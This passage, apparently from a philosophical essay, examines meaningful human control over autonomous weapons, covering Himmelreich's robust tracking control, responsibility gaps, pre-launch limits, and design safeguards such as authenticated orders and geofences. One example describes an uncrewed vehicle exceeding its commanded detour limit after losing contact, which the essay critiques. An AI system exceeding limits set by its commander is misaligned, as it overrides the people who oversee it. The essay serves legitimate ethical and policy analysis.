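The best reply is that most weapons that no one can contact after launch would fail tracking of reasons anyway. Suppose the two sides agree to a ceasefire an hour after launch. The enemy's tanks look the same as before, so no sensor will reveal that the reason for attacking them has gone. A weapon that cannot receive word of the ceasefire will attack, and its behaviour no longer varies with its commander's reasons. To satisfy the condition, a designer must either provide a communication link or keep the flight so short that the reasons are very unlikely to change. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues go further and call for a reasonable way to overrule the machine.

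An operator could use an override to force an attack that the weapon's software had rightly blocked. One solution is to let people cancel an attack but never compel one, so that the weapon fires only if neither its software nor any authorised person blocks the attack. This works well when holding fire is the safer choice, but less well for a gun like Phalanx, whose crew may die if the software or an officer wrongly stops it from firing at an incoming missile.

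## Himmelreich on the commander's control over risk

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) argues that choosing to launch a weapon can give a commander enough control to be responsible when it kills the wrong people, even if nobody can recall it after launch. His view does not require the commander to choose the target or the weapon to respond to moral reasons.

### Two ways to bomb surrendering soldiers

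In Himmelreich's example, a drone bombs surrendering soldiers because it mistakes them for legitimate targets, which Himmelreich calls an error of belief. In Sparrow's example, an aircraft knowingly bombs surrendering soldiers, which is an error of intent. Himmelreich thinks the commander has the same control in both cases. In each, the commander took a risk that the weapon would attack people it should have spared.

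Himmelreich grants, for the sake of argument, that responsibility requires control and that responsibility gaps would be a serious problem. He disputes only the claim that the commander had no relevant control.

Armies already hold commanders responsible for decisions that other people make. Himmelreich cites a United States Army regulation that makes commanders responsible for "everything their command does or fails to do". The comparison between soldiers and autonomous weapons is imperfect, since a soldier, unlike a weapon, can share the blame. But it suggests that a person can control events by giving orders, without being there when they happen.

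### Robust tracking control

Himmelreich calls this kind of control robust tracking control. A commander has it over an outcome if:

1. there is an order the commander can give;
2. if the commander gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations; and
3. if the commander did not give the order, the outcome would not occur in any relevantly similar situation.

The outcome "tracks" the order in the sense that it comes with the order and stays away without it. Moral reasons play no part.

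The phrase "in all relevantly similar situations" excludes luck. Suppose an officer fires a missile with a broken guidance system, and a gust of wind carries it into the right bunker. In the standard logic of "if" statements, "if the officer fired the missile, it would hit the bunker" is true because the officer did fire and the missile did hit. Himmelreich also requires that the missile would hit in all relevantly similar situations. In a slightly different wind it would have missed, so on his account the officer did not control whether it hit.

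Himmelreich does not specify which situations count as relevantly similar, though who has control depends on this. If they include every situation in which some component might fail, nobody controls anything, but if they include only situations exactly like the actual one, even the lucky officer has control. It seems reasonable to vary the weather, the timing and the enemy's movements as much as one would expect on such a mission. It is harder to say whether to include a rare software fault, and that may be people's main question about an autonomous weapon.

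Making an outcome more likely is not enough for control. If an order raises the chance of a forest fire from 1% to 20%, the commander does not control whether the forest burns, because it probably won't burn even with the order and could burn without it.

The definition also leaves out the order's content and the commander's intentions. If a faulty drone bombed the same hospital every time its commander told it to patrol, the commander would control whether it bombed the hospital, even without knowing about the fault. Odd as this sounds, Himmelreich wants control to cover unintended consequences, and he treats the commander's knowledge as a separate condition of responsibility.

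### Bombing a compound and patrolling a region

In a case called Command 1, a commander orders an autonomous weapon to bomb a particular enemy compound at a specific time, and it does. If the weapon is reliable, it would bomb the compound in all relevantly similar situations in which the commander gave the order, but would not bomb it without the order. The commander therefore controls whether the weapon bombs the compound. Critics of autonomous weapons can easily accept this, because the commander has picked the target and left the weapon little to select.

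In Command 2, a harder case, a commander orders a weapon to patrol a large region and engage legitimate targets, and then has no further communication with it. The weapon finds a possible target that it must engage immediately or not at all. It attacks, and the target turns out to be legitimate.

Roff and Moyes would say that this attack lacked human control, since no human ordered this particular attack. Himmelreich agrees that the commander did not control whether the weapon bombed this target. If a truck had taken another road or the weapon had searched the valleys in a different order, the same command would have led the weapon to bomb something else, or nothing.

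The commander does control something more abstract, however. Himmelreich distinguishes two outcomes:

- **Particular outcome:** the weapon goes out and bombs this target.
- **Probabilistic outcome:** the weapon goes out and bombs some target or none.

If the commander gives the order, the probabilistic outcome occurs however the patrol turns out. If the commander does not give it, the weapon stays in its hangar and the outcome does not occur. The commander therefore controls the probabilistic outcome under the definition.

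The outcome must include sending the weapon out, which Himmelreich's short descriptions omit but a footnote includes. Otherwise "some target or none" would be true with or without an order, and nobody can control something that is true regardless. The description also needs the words "or none". At one point Himmelreich describes the probabilistic outcome as the weapon going out and bombing some target, but the commander does not control that, because some patrols find nothing to attack.

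The reasoning about the particular outcome also has a small gap. Himmelreich offers the definition only as a sufficient condition for control, so failing to meet it does not prove that the commander lacks control over this bombing. The gap matters little, because Himmelreich's opponents already believe that the commander lacks this control.

By the same analysis, the commander controlled whether the drone went out to bomb any targets, but not whether it bombed the surrendering soldiers.

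### Responsible for what?

Many people would still want to hold the commander responsible for this particular bombing. Himmelreich points out that three claims cannot all be true:

- The commander does not control whether the weapon bombs this target.
- Responsibility requires control.
- The commander is responsible for the weapon's bombing of this target.

Rejecting any one of these blocks the responsibility gap argument, and philosophers have rejected each of them. On Fischer and Ravizza's less demanding account of control, the commander would probably have control over the particular bombing. Believers in moral luck deny that responsibility requires control, because they think people can be responsible for outcomes they couldn't control. Others deny it because they think people are responsible for whatever reflects their judgements and attitudes, or for whatever can be traced to an earlier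 choice they did control.

Himmelreich holds that the commander is responsible for taking the risk, but not for this bombing. We can be sure that the commander is responsible for something without being sure what. The case called Random Killing supports Himmelreich's view. A killer starts a machine that will kill exactly one of two victims at random, and it kills the first. The killer controlled only whether a victim died, not which one. Nobody would excuse the killer for that reason, so control over a probabilistic outcome seems to be enough for responsibility.

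But the killer's machine always kills somebody, so every possible outcome is a murder, whereas the patrol in Command 2 may destroy only enemy tanks, or nothing at all. A closer comparison would be a machine that pumps clean water to a village and, on one run in fifty, kills a bystander. Whoever starts it owes the bystander's family an explanation, but whether starting it was wrong depends on the odds, the alternatives and how badly the village needs water.

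Himmelreich's answer is also hard to reconcile with his own definition of a responsibility gap. If the commander is responsible only for the risk, and nobody is responsible for the bombing, the case still meets that definition and the gap remains.

Himmelreich could argue that "the killer is responsible for the first victim's death" may be true, depending on how such sentences work, because the killer controlled whether one of the two died. By the same reasoning, the commander may be responsible for this bombing. That would close the gap, but it would also reinstate the claim that Himmelreich set out to reject. It would then be simpler to drop the rule that people must have controlled a harm to be responsible for it, and to say that controlling the risk of it can be enough.

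### Answering for a decision without being to blame

Unlike the killer, the commander may have had good intentions, and the bombing of surrendering soldiers was the opposite of what the order was meant to achieve. Himmelreich uses the case Failed Rescue to show that a person can still be responsible for an outcome like this. In this case, an injured climber will die without help, and the commander of a mountain rescue team orders rangers to attempt a rescue that everyone knows is risky. The rescue fails, and the climber and one of the rangers die.

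The rescue commander is answerable for these deaths in the sense that they must explain and justify the decision to take the risk, and perhaps apologise. Whether the commander is also to blame depends on what evidence they had and whether the decision was consistent with the duties of the job. A reckless or negligent commander would be blameworthy.

Similarly, a drone commander could be answerable without being blameworthy. But the ranger presumably accepted the danger as part of the job, and the climber stood to gain from the attempt. The surrendering soldiers neither accepted the danger nor stood to gain. A justification that would satisfy the ranger's family might therefore not satisfy the soldiers' families.

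The philosopher Maximilian Kiener also separates answerability from blame, but he holds that people are answerable for the harm itself. In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), he borrows Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child without being at fault. It would be appalling for the driver to shrug this off as bad luck. Kiener argues that people are answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, whether or not they failed in that duty. The driver's answer can be short, but the child's parents are entitled to hear it.

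Kiener does not discuss Himmelreich, but under Kiener's view the commander would have to answer to the soldiers' families for the deaths of these particular men as well as for the general decision to run a risk. Himmelreich's view makes the commander answer only for the decision. Under Kiener's view, however, many other people would also have to answer for the deaths, including the engineers who wrote the software and the officials who approved it. Kiener admits that calling all of them to account would be impractical and that picking out a few would be arbitrary. Himmelreich's focus on orders at least lets the families start with the commander.

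Some critics will want more than answers. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, think the pressing question after a machine does harm is whom to blame or punish. Himmelreich's account does not guarantee that there will always be someone. If a machine kills surrendering soldiers after the commander made a reasonable decision on good evidence, a court may have nobody to convict. Failed Rescue suggests that this can be the right result, but it won't reassure anyone who, like Sparrow, wants assurance that someone can stand trial for a war crime.

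### Could the commander have known?

An opponent who concedes that the commander has control can still argue that the commander is not responsible because the mistake was unforeseeable. Himmelreich replies that no human or machine is perfect at telling legitimate targets from illegitimate ones, so any commander can foresee that mistakes might happen. Armies will also test the weapons before using them and tell commanders how likely they are to malfunction. The more that is at stake, the more we can expect a commander to find out.

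This seems right about mistakes in general, but it is less convincing about a fault that nobody had reason to look for. An officer may know that software sometimes fails without knowing that this drone mistakes a white flag for a rifle. Himmelreich calls the argument about foresight inconclusive.

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke attack the broader idea that people are responsible for whatever they knew might go wrong. Anyone who goes on holiday knows that they might be mugged or that their plane might crash. If they took sensible precautions, they are not responsible for either. The objection is aimed at other writers, but it applies to anyone who thinks that knowingly taking a risk is enough to make someone responsible for the result.

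Himmelreich does not think control and foresight are enough for responsibility, since they are only two of its conditions. The example of a traveller who is mugged on holiday is also a poor match for a military order. The traveller mainly risks their own life, and the mugger is a person who can take the blame. A commander puts other people at risk and has a duty to protect some of them. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke object to one argument for holding users responsible for what their machines do, but they also want to hold users responsible, because the machine acts freely only on the user's behalf.

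### Orders and moral reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also use Nozick's work on knowledge to define control, but their condition, tracking of reasons, requires the weapon's behaviour to respond to the relevant human moral reasons. Robust tracking control instead requires the outcome to depend on whether the commander gives an order. Himmelreich describes tracking of reasons as morally demanding, especially for the weapon, and robust tracking control as demanding for the commander, whose order must make the difference across a range of possible situations.

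A commander's robust tracking control can conflict with the weapon's tracking of reasons. Suppose a commander orders a weapon to bomb a compound where children sometimes shelter. A weapon that always carries out its orders gives the commander robust tracking control over the bombing, but it does not track reasons, because it would attack whether or not children were there. Engineers then improve the weapon so that it breaks off the attack when it detects children. It now responds better to moral reasons, but the commander no longer controls whether it bombs the compound, since in some similar situations it would not attack. The commander still controls a more complicated outcome, in which the weapon bombs the compound unless it detects children.

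Himmelreich's definition is a version of regulative control, which Fischer and Ravizza think is more than responsibility requires. Himmelreich chooses it partly because, if commanders have control even in this demanding sense, defenders of the responsibility gap cannot object that the test is too easy.

### How thin is this control?

The definition is demanding, but the outcome that a commander controls in Command 2 is very broad. "Some target or none" covers everything that could happen once the weapon is deployed, so controlling that outcome only means controlling whether the weapon is deployed.

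Suppose two weapons have the same orders to patrol the same region. One has a 2% chance of making an unlawful strike on each mission, and the other has a 30% chance. The table assumes that missions are independent and that each involves at most one unlawful strike.

| | 2% weapon | 30% weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Does the commander control whether the weapon bombs some target or none? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the commander control whether it bombs a particular target? | No | No |
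| Expected unlawful strikes in 10 missions | 0.2 | 3 |
| Chance of at least one unlawful strike in 10 missions | 18% | 97% |

By Himmelreich's definition, both commanders have the same control, although one weapon is fifteen times as likely to strike unlawfully. A weapon that struck unlawfully on every mission would give its commander even more control, because the unlawful strike would happen whenever the commander gave the order and never otherwise. This result makes sense for assigning responsibility, since someone who knowingly launches such a weapon is plainly guilty, but it would be absurd in a standard for acceptable weapons.

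Himmelreich can reply that control is "at most a partial ground" of responsibility, and that evidence and negligence settle who is to blame. A commander who has seen test results showing a 30% chance of an unlawful strike, and launches the weapon over a town anyway, is reckless. One who launches a weapon with a 2% chance for an important purpose may not be. If the tests showed 30% and the testers reported 2%, most of the blame belongs to the testers. It also helps to describe the outcomes as risks. The two commanders then have equal control, one over whether people face a 2% risk and the other over whether they face a 30% risk.

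This is a good reply to Himmelreich's question of whether a lack of control rules out the commander's responsibility. But a government could not use it to determine which of the two weapons is under adequate human control. Article 36 had already dismissed setting a few parameters for a weapon as too little, and launching one is an even weaker requirement.

*The Start Button Problem* (2025) applies similar reasoning to Sparrow's question and requires just as little for control. If a commander activates an autonomous weapon and it later kills the wrong person, the commander had control because they could choose whether to activate it. The paper concludes that the killing can therefore be an object of moral blame. That conclusion is premature, since Failed Rescue shows that someone can choose to take a risk and not deserve blame for the result.

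Himmelreich also leaves open how improbable an event can be and still count as part of the outcome that the commander controls. A one-in-a-billion accident could happen on a patrol, but it seems odd to call it part of the risk the officer decided to take. The argument also applies only to commanders who can really choose not to use the weapon and whose refusal would not itself risk harm. It does not cover a captain whose ship will sink unless its guns fire at incoming missiles.

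### Control gaps

In *Artificial agents*, the philosophers Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) reject Himmelreich's definition of a responsibility gap. They call it an "anthropomorphic mistake" to ask whether a human who did what the machine did would have been responsible. They argue that if the machine is not a moral agent, a young child is a better comparison, and we do not think something is missing when nobody blames a young child.

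They also argue that the idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. They define a gap as a case where blame is fitting for what a machine did, but no human can be blamed. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and there can only be a reason to do what is possible. So if blame is fitting, it must be possible to blame someone, and there is no gap.

The argument about incoherence does not affect Himmelreich's definition, which only compares what happened with what a human might have done and never claims that blame is fitting. The comparison with children is a better objection, but it does not affect the argument about control. An adult who sends a child into a dangerous situation may have to answer for what the child does there, and Veluwenkamp and Hindriks accept that people can be indirectly to blame for what a machine does. Himmelreich also doubts that responsibility gaps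 are a problem in themselves. Veluwenkamp's later paper, *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), proposes replacing the concept with two more precise ones, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments.

The most useful idea in the reply is what Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call a control gap. A machine has one if its actual control over what it does falls short of the moral control it should have, or should at least imitate. In practice, such a machine exposes people to a morally unacceptable risk. They compare a drunk driver with a sober one who has an accident after being blinded by the sun. Both may kill someone, but only the drunk driver imposed an unacceptable risk.

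Unlike Himmelreich's definition, this distinguishes the two weapons. If the highest acceptable chance of an unlawful strike were 5% per mission, the 30% weapon would have a control gap and the 2% weapon would not. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks do not propose a figure, and any figure would be controversial. They place the duty to close control gaps on designers, manufacturers and regulators, so a commander who receives a defective weapon is not the only one accountable for it.

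Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke criticised an earlier version of this account. They argued that an employee who makes far fewer mistakes than average gets no "moral discount", and that a wrong the employee does commit is not an accident just because such wrongs are rare. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks reply that a machine is not acceptable merely because it makes fewer mistakes than people do, since the standard for machines may be higher. Even a higher standard would permit some risk, and one may reasonably ask why the people killed by a weapon that meets the standard had to bear that risk.

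### A design for control by order

Himmelreich sets no technical requirements. The ones below are derived from the definition of control and from what Himmelreich says about foresight and answerability.

#### No action without an authenticated order

The outcome must not occur unless the commander gives the order, so the weapon has to stay inert until it receives an order and verifies its source. A cryptographic signature could provide that verification. Each order should also carry a unique number, so that an enemy cannot record an order and retransmit it later. If the weapon receives a garbled order, it should do nothing.

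#### One authority per weapon

Himmelreich assumes that commanders' domains do not overlap. If two officers independently order the same strike, neither order makes the difference, because the weapon would have attacked on the other order alone. Kiener considers a similar case, in which two assassins shoot the same victim at the same moment, and holds that both are fully responsible. Himmelreich could agree, since the definition gives only a sufficient condition, but the definition would not explain why both are responsible. A design can avoid the problem more simply by giving one commander authority over each weapon and cancelling that commander's credentials when someone else takes over.

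Robust tracking control is hard to reconcile with a common safeguard, the rule that two people must both approve a launch. Neither person can launch the weapon alone, so neither clearly has such control over it, although each can prevent the launch. An army could treat the pair as a single authority, but Himmelreich leaves collective decisions for later work.

#### Protection against takeover

If an enemy can hack the weapon or send it false orders, it may attack without any order from its commander. The designer must secure the weapon's software against tampering before launch and during the mission. A weapon that accepts no new instructions in flight is easier to protect, but its commander cannot recall it.

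#### Measured error rates

Both weapons in the example meet the definition of control, but commanders still need the error rate to decide whether the risk is justified, and other people need it to judge whether the commanders decided well. Measuring it takes a lot of testing. A weapon with a true unlawful strike rate of 2% would still have about a 5% chance of completing 149 test missions without an unlawful strike, so testers would need roughly 150 clean missions in a row to be reasonably confident that the rate was below 2%.

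That result would hold only for conditions like those of the test. *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* argues that no simple score between 0 and 1 can express how reliable a weapon is. A drone that makes mistakes on 2% of missions over open desert might make them on 30% of missions over a town. The commander should see separate error rates for different terrain, weather and types of target, and a warning about untested conditions.

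#### A record of orders

A commander cannot properly answer for an order if nobody can establish what it was. The army should record the exact order, who gave it and when, and which test results that person had seen. All this information exists before launch, so investigators can judge the commander's decision to take the risk without data from the weapon.

#### What the weapon can do without

Himmelreich's account does not require a continuous data link to the weapon. In his Command 2 case, the commander has no contact with the weapon after giving the order but still controls the probabilistic outcome. The weapon also does not need to recognise moral reasons, as long as it reliably does nothing without an order. This makes the account much easier to satisfy than Sharkey's conditions or the requirement to track reasons, and a long-range weapon like Harpy could meet it.

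A link would still give the commander more control, because with a working recall signal they could decide an hour into the patrol whether it should continue. The wording of the order also matters. If the commander sends the weapon to a valley with a single radar and tells it to attack only radars, it will bomb that radar in nearly all similar situations, and Command 2 is then almost the same as Command 1.

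## Limits set before launch

Himmelreich's commander gains control by narrowing the order, and the fifth account treats such narrowing as the main way to control a weapon. Its defenders think careful planning can keep a weapon under control even if nobody can recall it.

### Control without recall

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, looked for the meaning of control in weapons that armed forces already use without controversy. A fighter pilot may fire at an aircraft too far away to see, relying entirely on sensors and computers, and a computer then guides the missile. At least 30 countries have defences that engage incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft by themselves under human supervision. Horowitz and Scharre conclude that control over such weapons has three elements:

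1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
3. Design, testing and training ensure that they can control the weapon's use effectively.

The first element, like Roff and Moyes's premise, rules out pressing a button without understanding. The second allows operators to rely on other people's decisions. A pilot need not have chosen the target, but each person involved is responsible for their own part.

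None of the elements requires a way to recall the weapon. Sharkey's group had demanded one in 2014, along with "full" awareness of the target area. Horowitz and Scharre reply that nobody can recall a thrown rock, and that people have attacked without perfect awareness since at least the catapult. If almost no weapon in history has met a standard, failing to meet it does not distinguish autonomous weapons from earlier ones.

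The comparison with a thrown rock is a good reply to the claim that control always requires the ability to recall a weapon. It is less convincing for a weapon that searches for hours, because a rock lands within seconds and is usually aimed at something the thrower has seen. Horowitz and Scharre also recognise that a faulty autonomous weapon could attack many wrong targets in succession. They leave open whether control belongs with the commander who sets the rules of engagement, the one who orders a particular attack, or the weapon's designers.

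### Who decides in an air strike

In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018), Merel Ekelhof argues that the debate pays too much attention to the moment of firing. Ekelhof spoke with more than 50 military practitioners and took part in targeting courses and exercises. In NATO operations, the alliance's governing council first decides to intervene and approves broad sets of targets, such as air defences or supply depots. Six overlapping phases follow.

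| Phase | What people decide |
|---|---|
| 1. Objectives | The force commander turns political aims into military tasks, with limits on civilian harm |
| 2. Target development | Staff study the enemy's systems, check the intelligence and the law, and rank possible targets for the commander to approve or reject |
| 3. Capabilities | Staff match weapons to targets and estimate the harm to civilians |
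| 4. Assignment | The commander gives final approval and assigns the targets to units |
| 5. Mission | A unit plans the attack in more detail and carries it out |
| 6. Assessment | Staff judge whether the attack was effective and lawful, which informs the next round |

Nobody fires a weapon before the fifth phase. In *Autonomous weapons*, an ICRC blog post, Ekelhof describes an F-16 pilot who bombs a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an aim point, an estimate of civilian harm, a recommended type of bomb and a weather forecast. The pilot then flies within range of the compound, probably without ever seeing it. The aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bomb, the pilot presses a switch, and the bomb steers itself to the coordinates by satellite navigation.

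The pilot neither gathers intelligence about the target nor analyses whether the attack is lawful, but trusts the people who did so earlier. When a target turns up at short notice, the pilot may not know what kind of target it is. Ekelhof concludes that armies distribute control among many people, so it is a mistake to look for control only in the person who fires.

The F-16 pilot is in the loop, but planners elsewhere had already made most of the judgements that Article 36 calls for. This is strong evidence that control does not have to lie with whoever fires. It supports the case for autonomous weapons less strongly, because the planners chose this particular compound. If they send an autonomous weapon to find tanks, they choose only an area and a type of target, and nobody checks the intelligence on the specific vehicle it hits.

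### Narrowing what the weapon can do

Wood, who calls the attack-by-attack standard a ban in disguise, thinks planners can make up for this by restricting what the weapon can attack. The most basic restrictions are physical. A weapon that carries one grenade cannot bring down a multi-storey building, and one with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away, whatever its software does.

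Planners can also limit where, when and for how long the weapon operates. Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that detects targets by radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car, but not from a tractor or a bulldozer. A planner who knows this can keep it away from farmland and building sites, or use it only at night, when farmers are very unlikely to be out but enemy tanks may be.

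Suppose 10 tanks and 10 tractors are moving around by day, and the weapon is equally likely to find and attack any of them. Half of its attacks will hit tractors. If the 10 tanks and only one tractor are out at night, the proportion falls to 1 in 11, even with the same sensors. That may still be too high. Farmers often work after dark at harvest time, so the planner would also need to know the season and the local crops.

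Planners can also restrict the target profile by requiring several sensors to agree before the weapon attacks, raising the confidence it needs, or loading a list of markings that rule out an attack. They can switch off a sensor that does not suit the conditions. A tank on soft ground, for instance, may cause too little vibration to detect, so a weapon that required a vibration reading would never fire at it.

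Wood expects reliability to increase with the variety of sensors, but this depends on whether the sensors make different mistakes. If two sensors each mistake one tractor in ten for a tank, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about only one tractor in a hundred. But a large tractor is loud and heavy, so a microphone and a vibration sensor will tend to be wrong about the same tractors, and the combined error could stay close to one in ten. A camera would probably help more, except in fog or smoke.

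Sean Welsh provides the terms for this kind of control in *We need to keep humans in the loop when robots fight wars*, published in The Conversation. People in the "policy loop" define the rules that a weapon follows, and the weapon carries them out in the "firing loop". Wood holds that meaningful control requires people only in the policy loop.

The legal scholar Tim McFarland takes a similar view in the ICRC's *Autonomous control is human control*. He argues that the choice is between a decision that someone makes "live" during an attack and a decision process that people wrote into software beforehand. But people write all software, including software that works badly, so human authorship cannot be enough for control. McFarland therefore asks for whatever measures will ensure that the operation follows the commander's intent and the law. These measures may or may not include a person in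 or on the loop.

Even the campaigners have moved some way towards this approach. Article 36's *Autonomy in weapons systems* (2019) bases its proposal for regulation on how a system functions and which parameters people must understand and manage. The group also argues against weapons that target people, whereas Wood's account does not rule them out.

### Extending a person's will

Wood describes a weapon under this kind of control as "will-extending". Suppose a soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one square of a map and launches a weapon that can do so. The soldier wanted to destroy each armoured vehicle it attacks, even without having seen it. If the weapon hits a bulldozer instead, Wood says it was still under control, provided the soldier knew this might happen and took precautions. Wood compares this to throwing a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing.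 The thrower knows civilians may be inside, and controls the grenade but not everything the explosion does.

A person who launches a weapon controls it, in Wood's sense, only if they understand it well enough to reasonably foresee what it will do and know how to restrict it. This is more demanding than Himmelreich's definition, which does not require the commander to know what the weapon will do. But a reckless user can still have control, as in Wood's example of firing blindly into the air. Wood treats whether the attack was permissible as a separate question.

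A "will-offloading" system, by contrast, takes over the user's judgement. Wood's main example is software that recommends targets to an analyst. The analyst formally makes every decision, but automation bias can lead them to accept its recommendations by default. According to Wood, someone who always defers to the software has no meaningful control. An off-the-loop weapon could therefore be under better control than a system with a human in the loop.

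Wood argues that setting a weapon's target profile differs in kind from setting the criteria for target-recommending software, though an officer might seem to do much the same in both cases. In Wood's account, the person launching a weapon has to think through the whole attack beforehand, whereas people using the software get involved only after it has produced an answer.

That difference is unlikely to hold in practice, because planners use software too. Ekelhof reports estimates that intelligence staff do 85 to 90% of the work of targeting, and describes American projects to automate parts of that work. Software that filters surveillance footage or labels an object as hostile affects what planners believe about an area. An officer could accept a recommended search area and target profile without question and then launch a weapon that Wood would call will-extending. The distinction is more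 useful when applied to how people make a decision than to types of machine. Wood allows that good design and training can keep recommendation software from replacing its user's judgement.

### Command in place of control

Some writers want to replace "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command". S. Kate Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) proposes that a commander sign an "advance control directive" before a weapon operates out of contact. Devitt models this on the advance care directive, in which patients state which treatments they would want if they became unable to decide.

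The directive would describe the weapon, the conditions it can work in, and the missions the commander authorises. It would also set out the legal obligations, the commander's aims and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for which functions. It would cover safety procedures, the recovery of damaged machines, and the records the system must keep.

Devitt is particularly concerned with machines that work too fast or too slowly for people to supervise. A defence against cyberattacks may react before anyone notices the attack, while an underwater vehicle may do almost nothing for weeks, so people watching it stop paying attention. Before signing, the commander and a team of legal, technical and operational experts would therefore rehearse the mission in simulation, slowed down or sped up until they could follow each decision.

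This adds both a new name and a procedure to Wood's account. A patient's consent may be invalid if the doctors withheld important facts. Devitt thinks the same should apply to a commander's authorisation, so an officer who had received only part of the test results would not have properly authorised the mission.

Devitt acknowledges that the medical comparison also reveals a weakness. There is a lot of evidence that advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and real situations differ from what anyone planned for. Devitt replies that designers can limit a machine to a few functions, and that it will keep to the agreement. But the medical plans failed because circumstances changed, and a machine that keeps to its instructions can fail for the same reason. A weapon out of contact also has nobody to interpret its instructions,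 as relatives and doctors do for a patient at the bedside.

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) uses the term differently. It draws on mission command, a military philosophy in which a leader explains what a mission should achieve and leaves subordinates to work out how. In the paper's fictional example, an uncrewed vehicle carries a wounded soldier to a field hospital. The commander tells it to stay concealed and to report with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7%. The vehicle asks for guidance, but the message does not get through, so it takes the detour. The commander approves when contact returns.

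The vehicle exceeded its limit to fulfil the commander's broader intent, and Hepworth and colleagues present this as a success. The same behaviour would be alarming in a weapon. A drone that found no tanks in its approved area and lost contact might infer that its commander would want it to search the next valley, where there are farms. Devitt's directive makes the limits more explicit, whereas this version of command lets the machine relax them when they conflict with the commander's intent. A weapon could still have some discretion over its route or speed, provided no interpretation of its orders allowed it to attack outside the approved area, time or target profile.

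### When the facts change after launch

A plan depends on facts that may change while the weapon is in the air. Wood notes that circumstances can change even between firing a bullet and hitting the target, and says precautions must become more extensive as that interval grows. This principle doesn't specify how long an interval is too long.

The answer depends on how quickly the planner's knowledge goes out of date. Suppose an area is empty of civilians at launch, and in each hour there is a chance p that some will arrive. If that chance stays constant, the probability that civilians have arrived after t hours is

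1 − (1 − p)^t

With p at 2%, the probability is about 11% after six hours, 38% after a day and 77% after three days. A planner who accepts no more than 5% would have to set the weapon's timer to about two and a half hours. In a remote part of the sea, p might be only 0.01%, and the probability would take about three weeks to reach 5%, so no single time limit could suit both places.

In practice, p is rarely constant. People may set out for a market at dawn or return home when shelling stops, so the timer should run out before any change that the planner can predict. Ekelhof gives the example of insurgents who use a hospital as a command centre. A week later they may have left and local people may be using the building again, so a weapon still following the original plan would be attacking a hospital. Some information can also become outdated everywhere at once. A ceasefire, for example, makes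 an attack wrong even in an empty sea.

The law may require an attack to be called off, and nobody can do that without a link to the weapon. Defenders of this account can reply that nobody can stop an artillery shell in flight either. But a shell lands soon after firing, and an army that builds a long-range weapon without a data link has itself made the attack impossible to cancel. If a version with a recall signal is available, the planner needs a good reason not to use it, such as enemy jamming or the need to hide the weapon's position.

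Surrender is harder to plan for. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) sets out the legal duty to spare anyone who has clearly expressed an intention to surrender or who is defenceless because of wounds, sickness, unconsciousness or shipwreck. Wood's anti-tank weapon cannot detect a white flag by radar, sound or vibration. A planner could set the weapon to attack only when it detects the noise of a running engine, so that a crew could protect themselves by switching off the engine and walking away. But this would help only crews who knew about it, and an army would be reluctant to tell the enemy how to hide tanks from the weapon.

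Limits on place and time help even less with weapons that target soldiers on foot, because soldiers surrender in the same places where they fight. A planner using these weapons would need either sensors that recognise surrender or a person who can intervene.

Missions that last for days combine these problems. Wood cites anti-tank mines as weapons that people can control without watching them, but mines are an awkward precedent for long missions because one may remain live after the war and destroy a civilian lorry.

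Amoroso and Tamburrini argue in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that a human must remain a "fail-safe actor", roughly someone who can prevent a malfunction from leading to an unlawful attack. A timer helps by stopping a faulty weapon after an hour, but it cannot detect a fault in the first minute. Longer missions therefore need periodic contact, and the weapon must disarm itself unless a planner checks the latest intelligence and renews its permission.

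### Does anyone hold enough responsibility?

If many people share control of a weapon, each may have too little control to be held responsible for an attack. Lena Trabucco, writing for the Modern War Institute, imagines a drone that finds enemy fighters in a vehicle and requests permission to strike. It predicts that the vehicle will reach a residential area within fifteen seconds. The drone fires while the operator is still deciding, and kills six noncombatants. Public discussion focuses on the operator. Trabucco thinks it should also cover the developers who set limits on the drone's behaviour and the planner who allowed it to strike in remote areas.

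Including more people makes it easier to see where things went wrong but may make it harder to find anyone to blame. Suppose an attack depends on ten people's independent judgements, each of which is right 99% of the time. The chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.99^10, or almost 10%, even if everyone is careful.

Hepworth and colleagues place accountability with the military unit and rely on its existing rules and doctrine. That may be a good way to correct faults, but a court cannot imprison a unit, and the bereaved relatives in Sparrow's argument want to know who was responsible. Horowitz and Scharre give a better answer. They want a "clearly identifiable person" to decide whether to use lethal force, while everyone else involved remains accountable for their own part.

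Naming one person risks putting them in the position Devitt warns of, where soldiers become a "moral crumple zone", blamed for the failures of a complex system in which they had little real say. An officer who signs for a weapon ten minutes before launch, with no access to the test results and no practical way to refuse, would be in this position. The officer therefore needs time to study the plan and authority to reject it. The officer would then be responsible for relying on the ten judgements together, but not for a mistake that a careful check could not have found.

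### Building the limits into the weapon

Wood explicitly mentions limited range and warheads, self-deactivation after an hour, and adjustable target profiles. Horowitz and Scharre list time limits, safeties and protection against tampering, which they take partly from American policy. The details below are derived from what the account requires.

A geofence around the approved area has to allow for position errors and the warhead's range of injury. If the weapon's estimate of its position can be wrong by 200 metres and its warhead can injure people 100 metres away, the fence must lie 300 metres inside the approved boundary. A square area with sides of two kilometres then shrinks to one with sides of 1.4 kilometres, about half the original area. An enemy may also jam or falsify satellite navigation, so the weapon needs another way to estimate its position, and it should hold its fire if the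 two estimates disagree.

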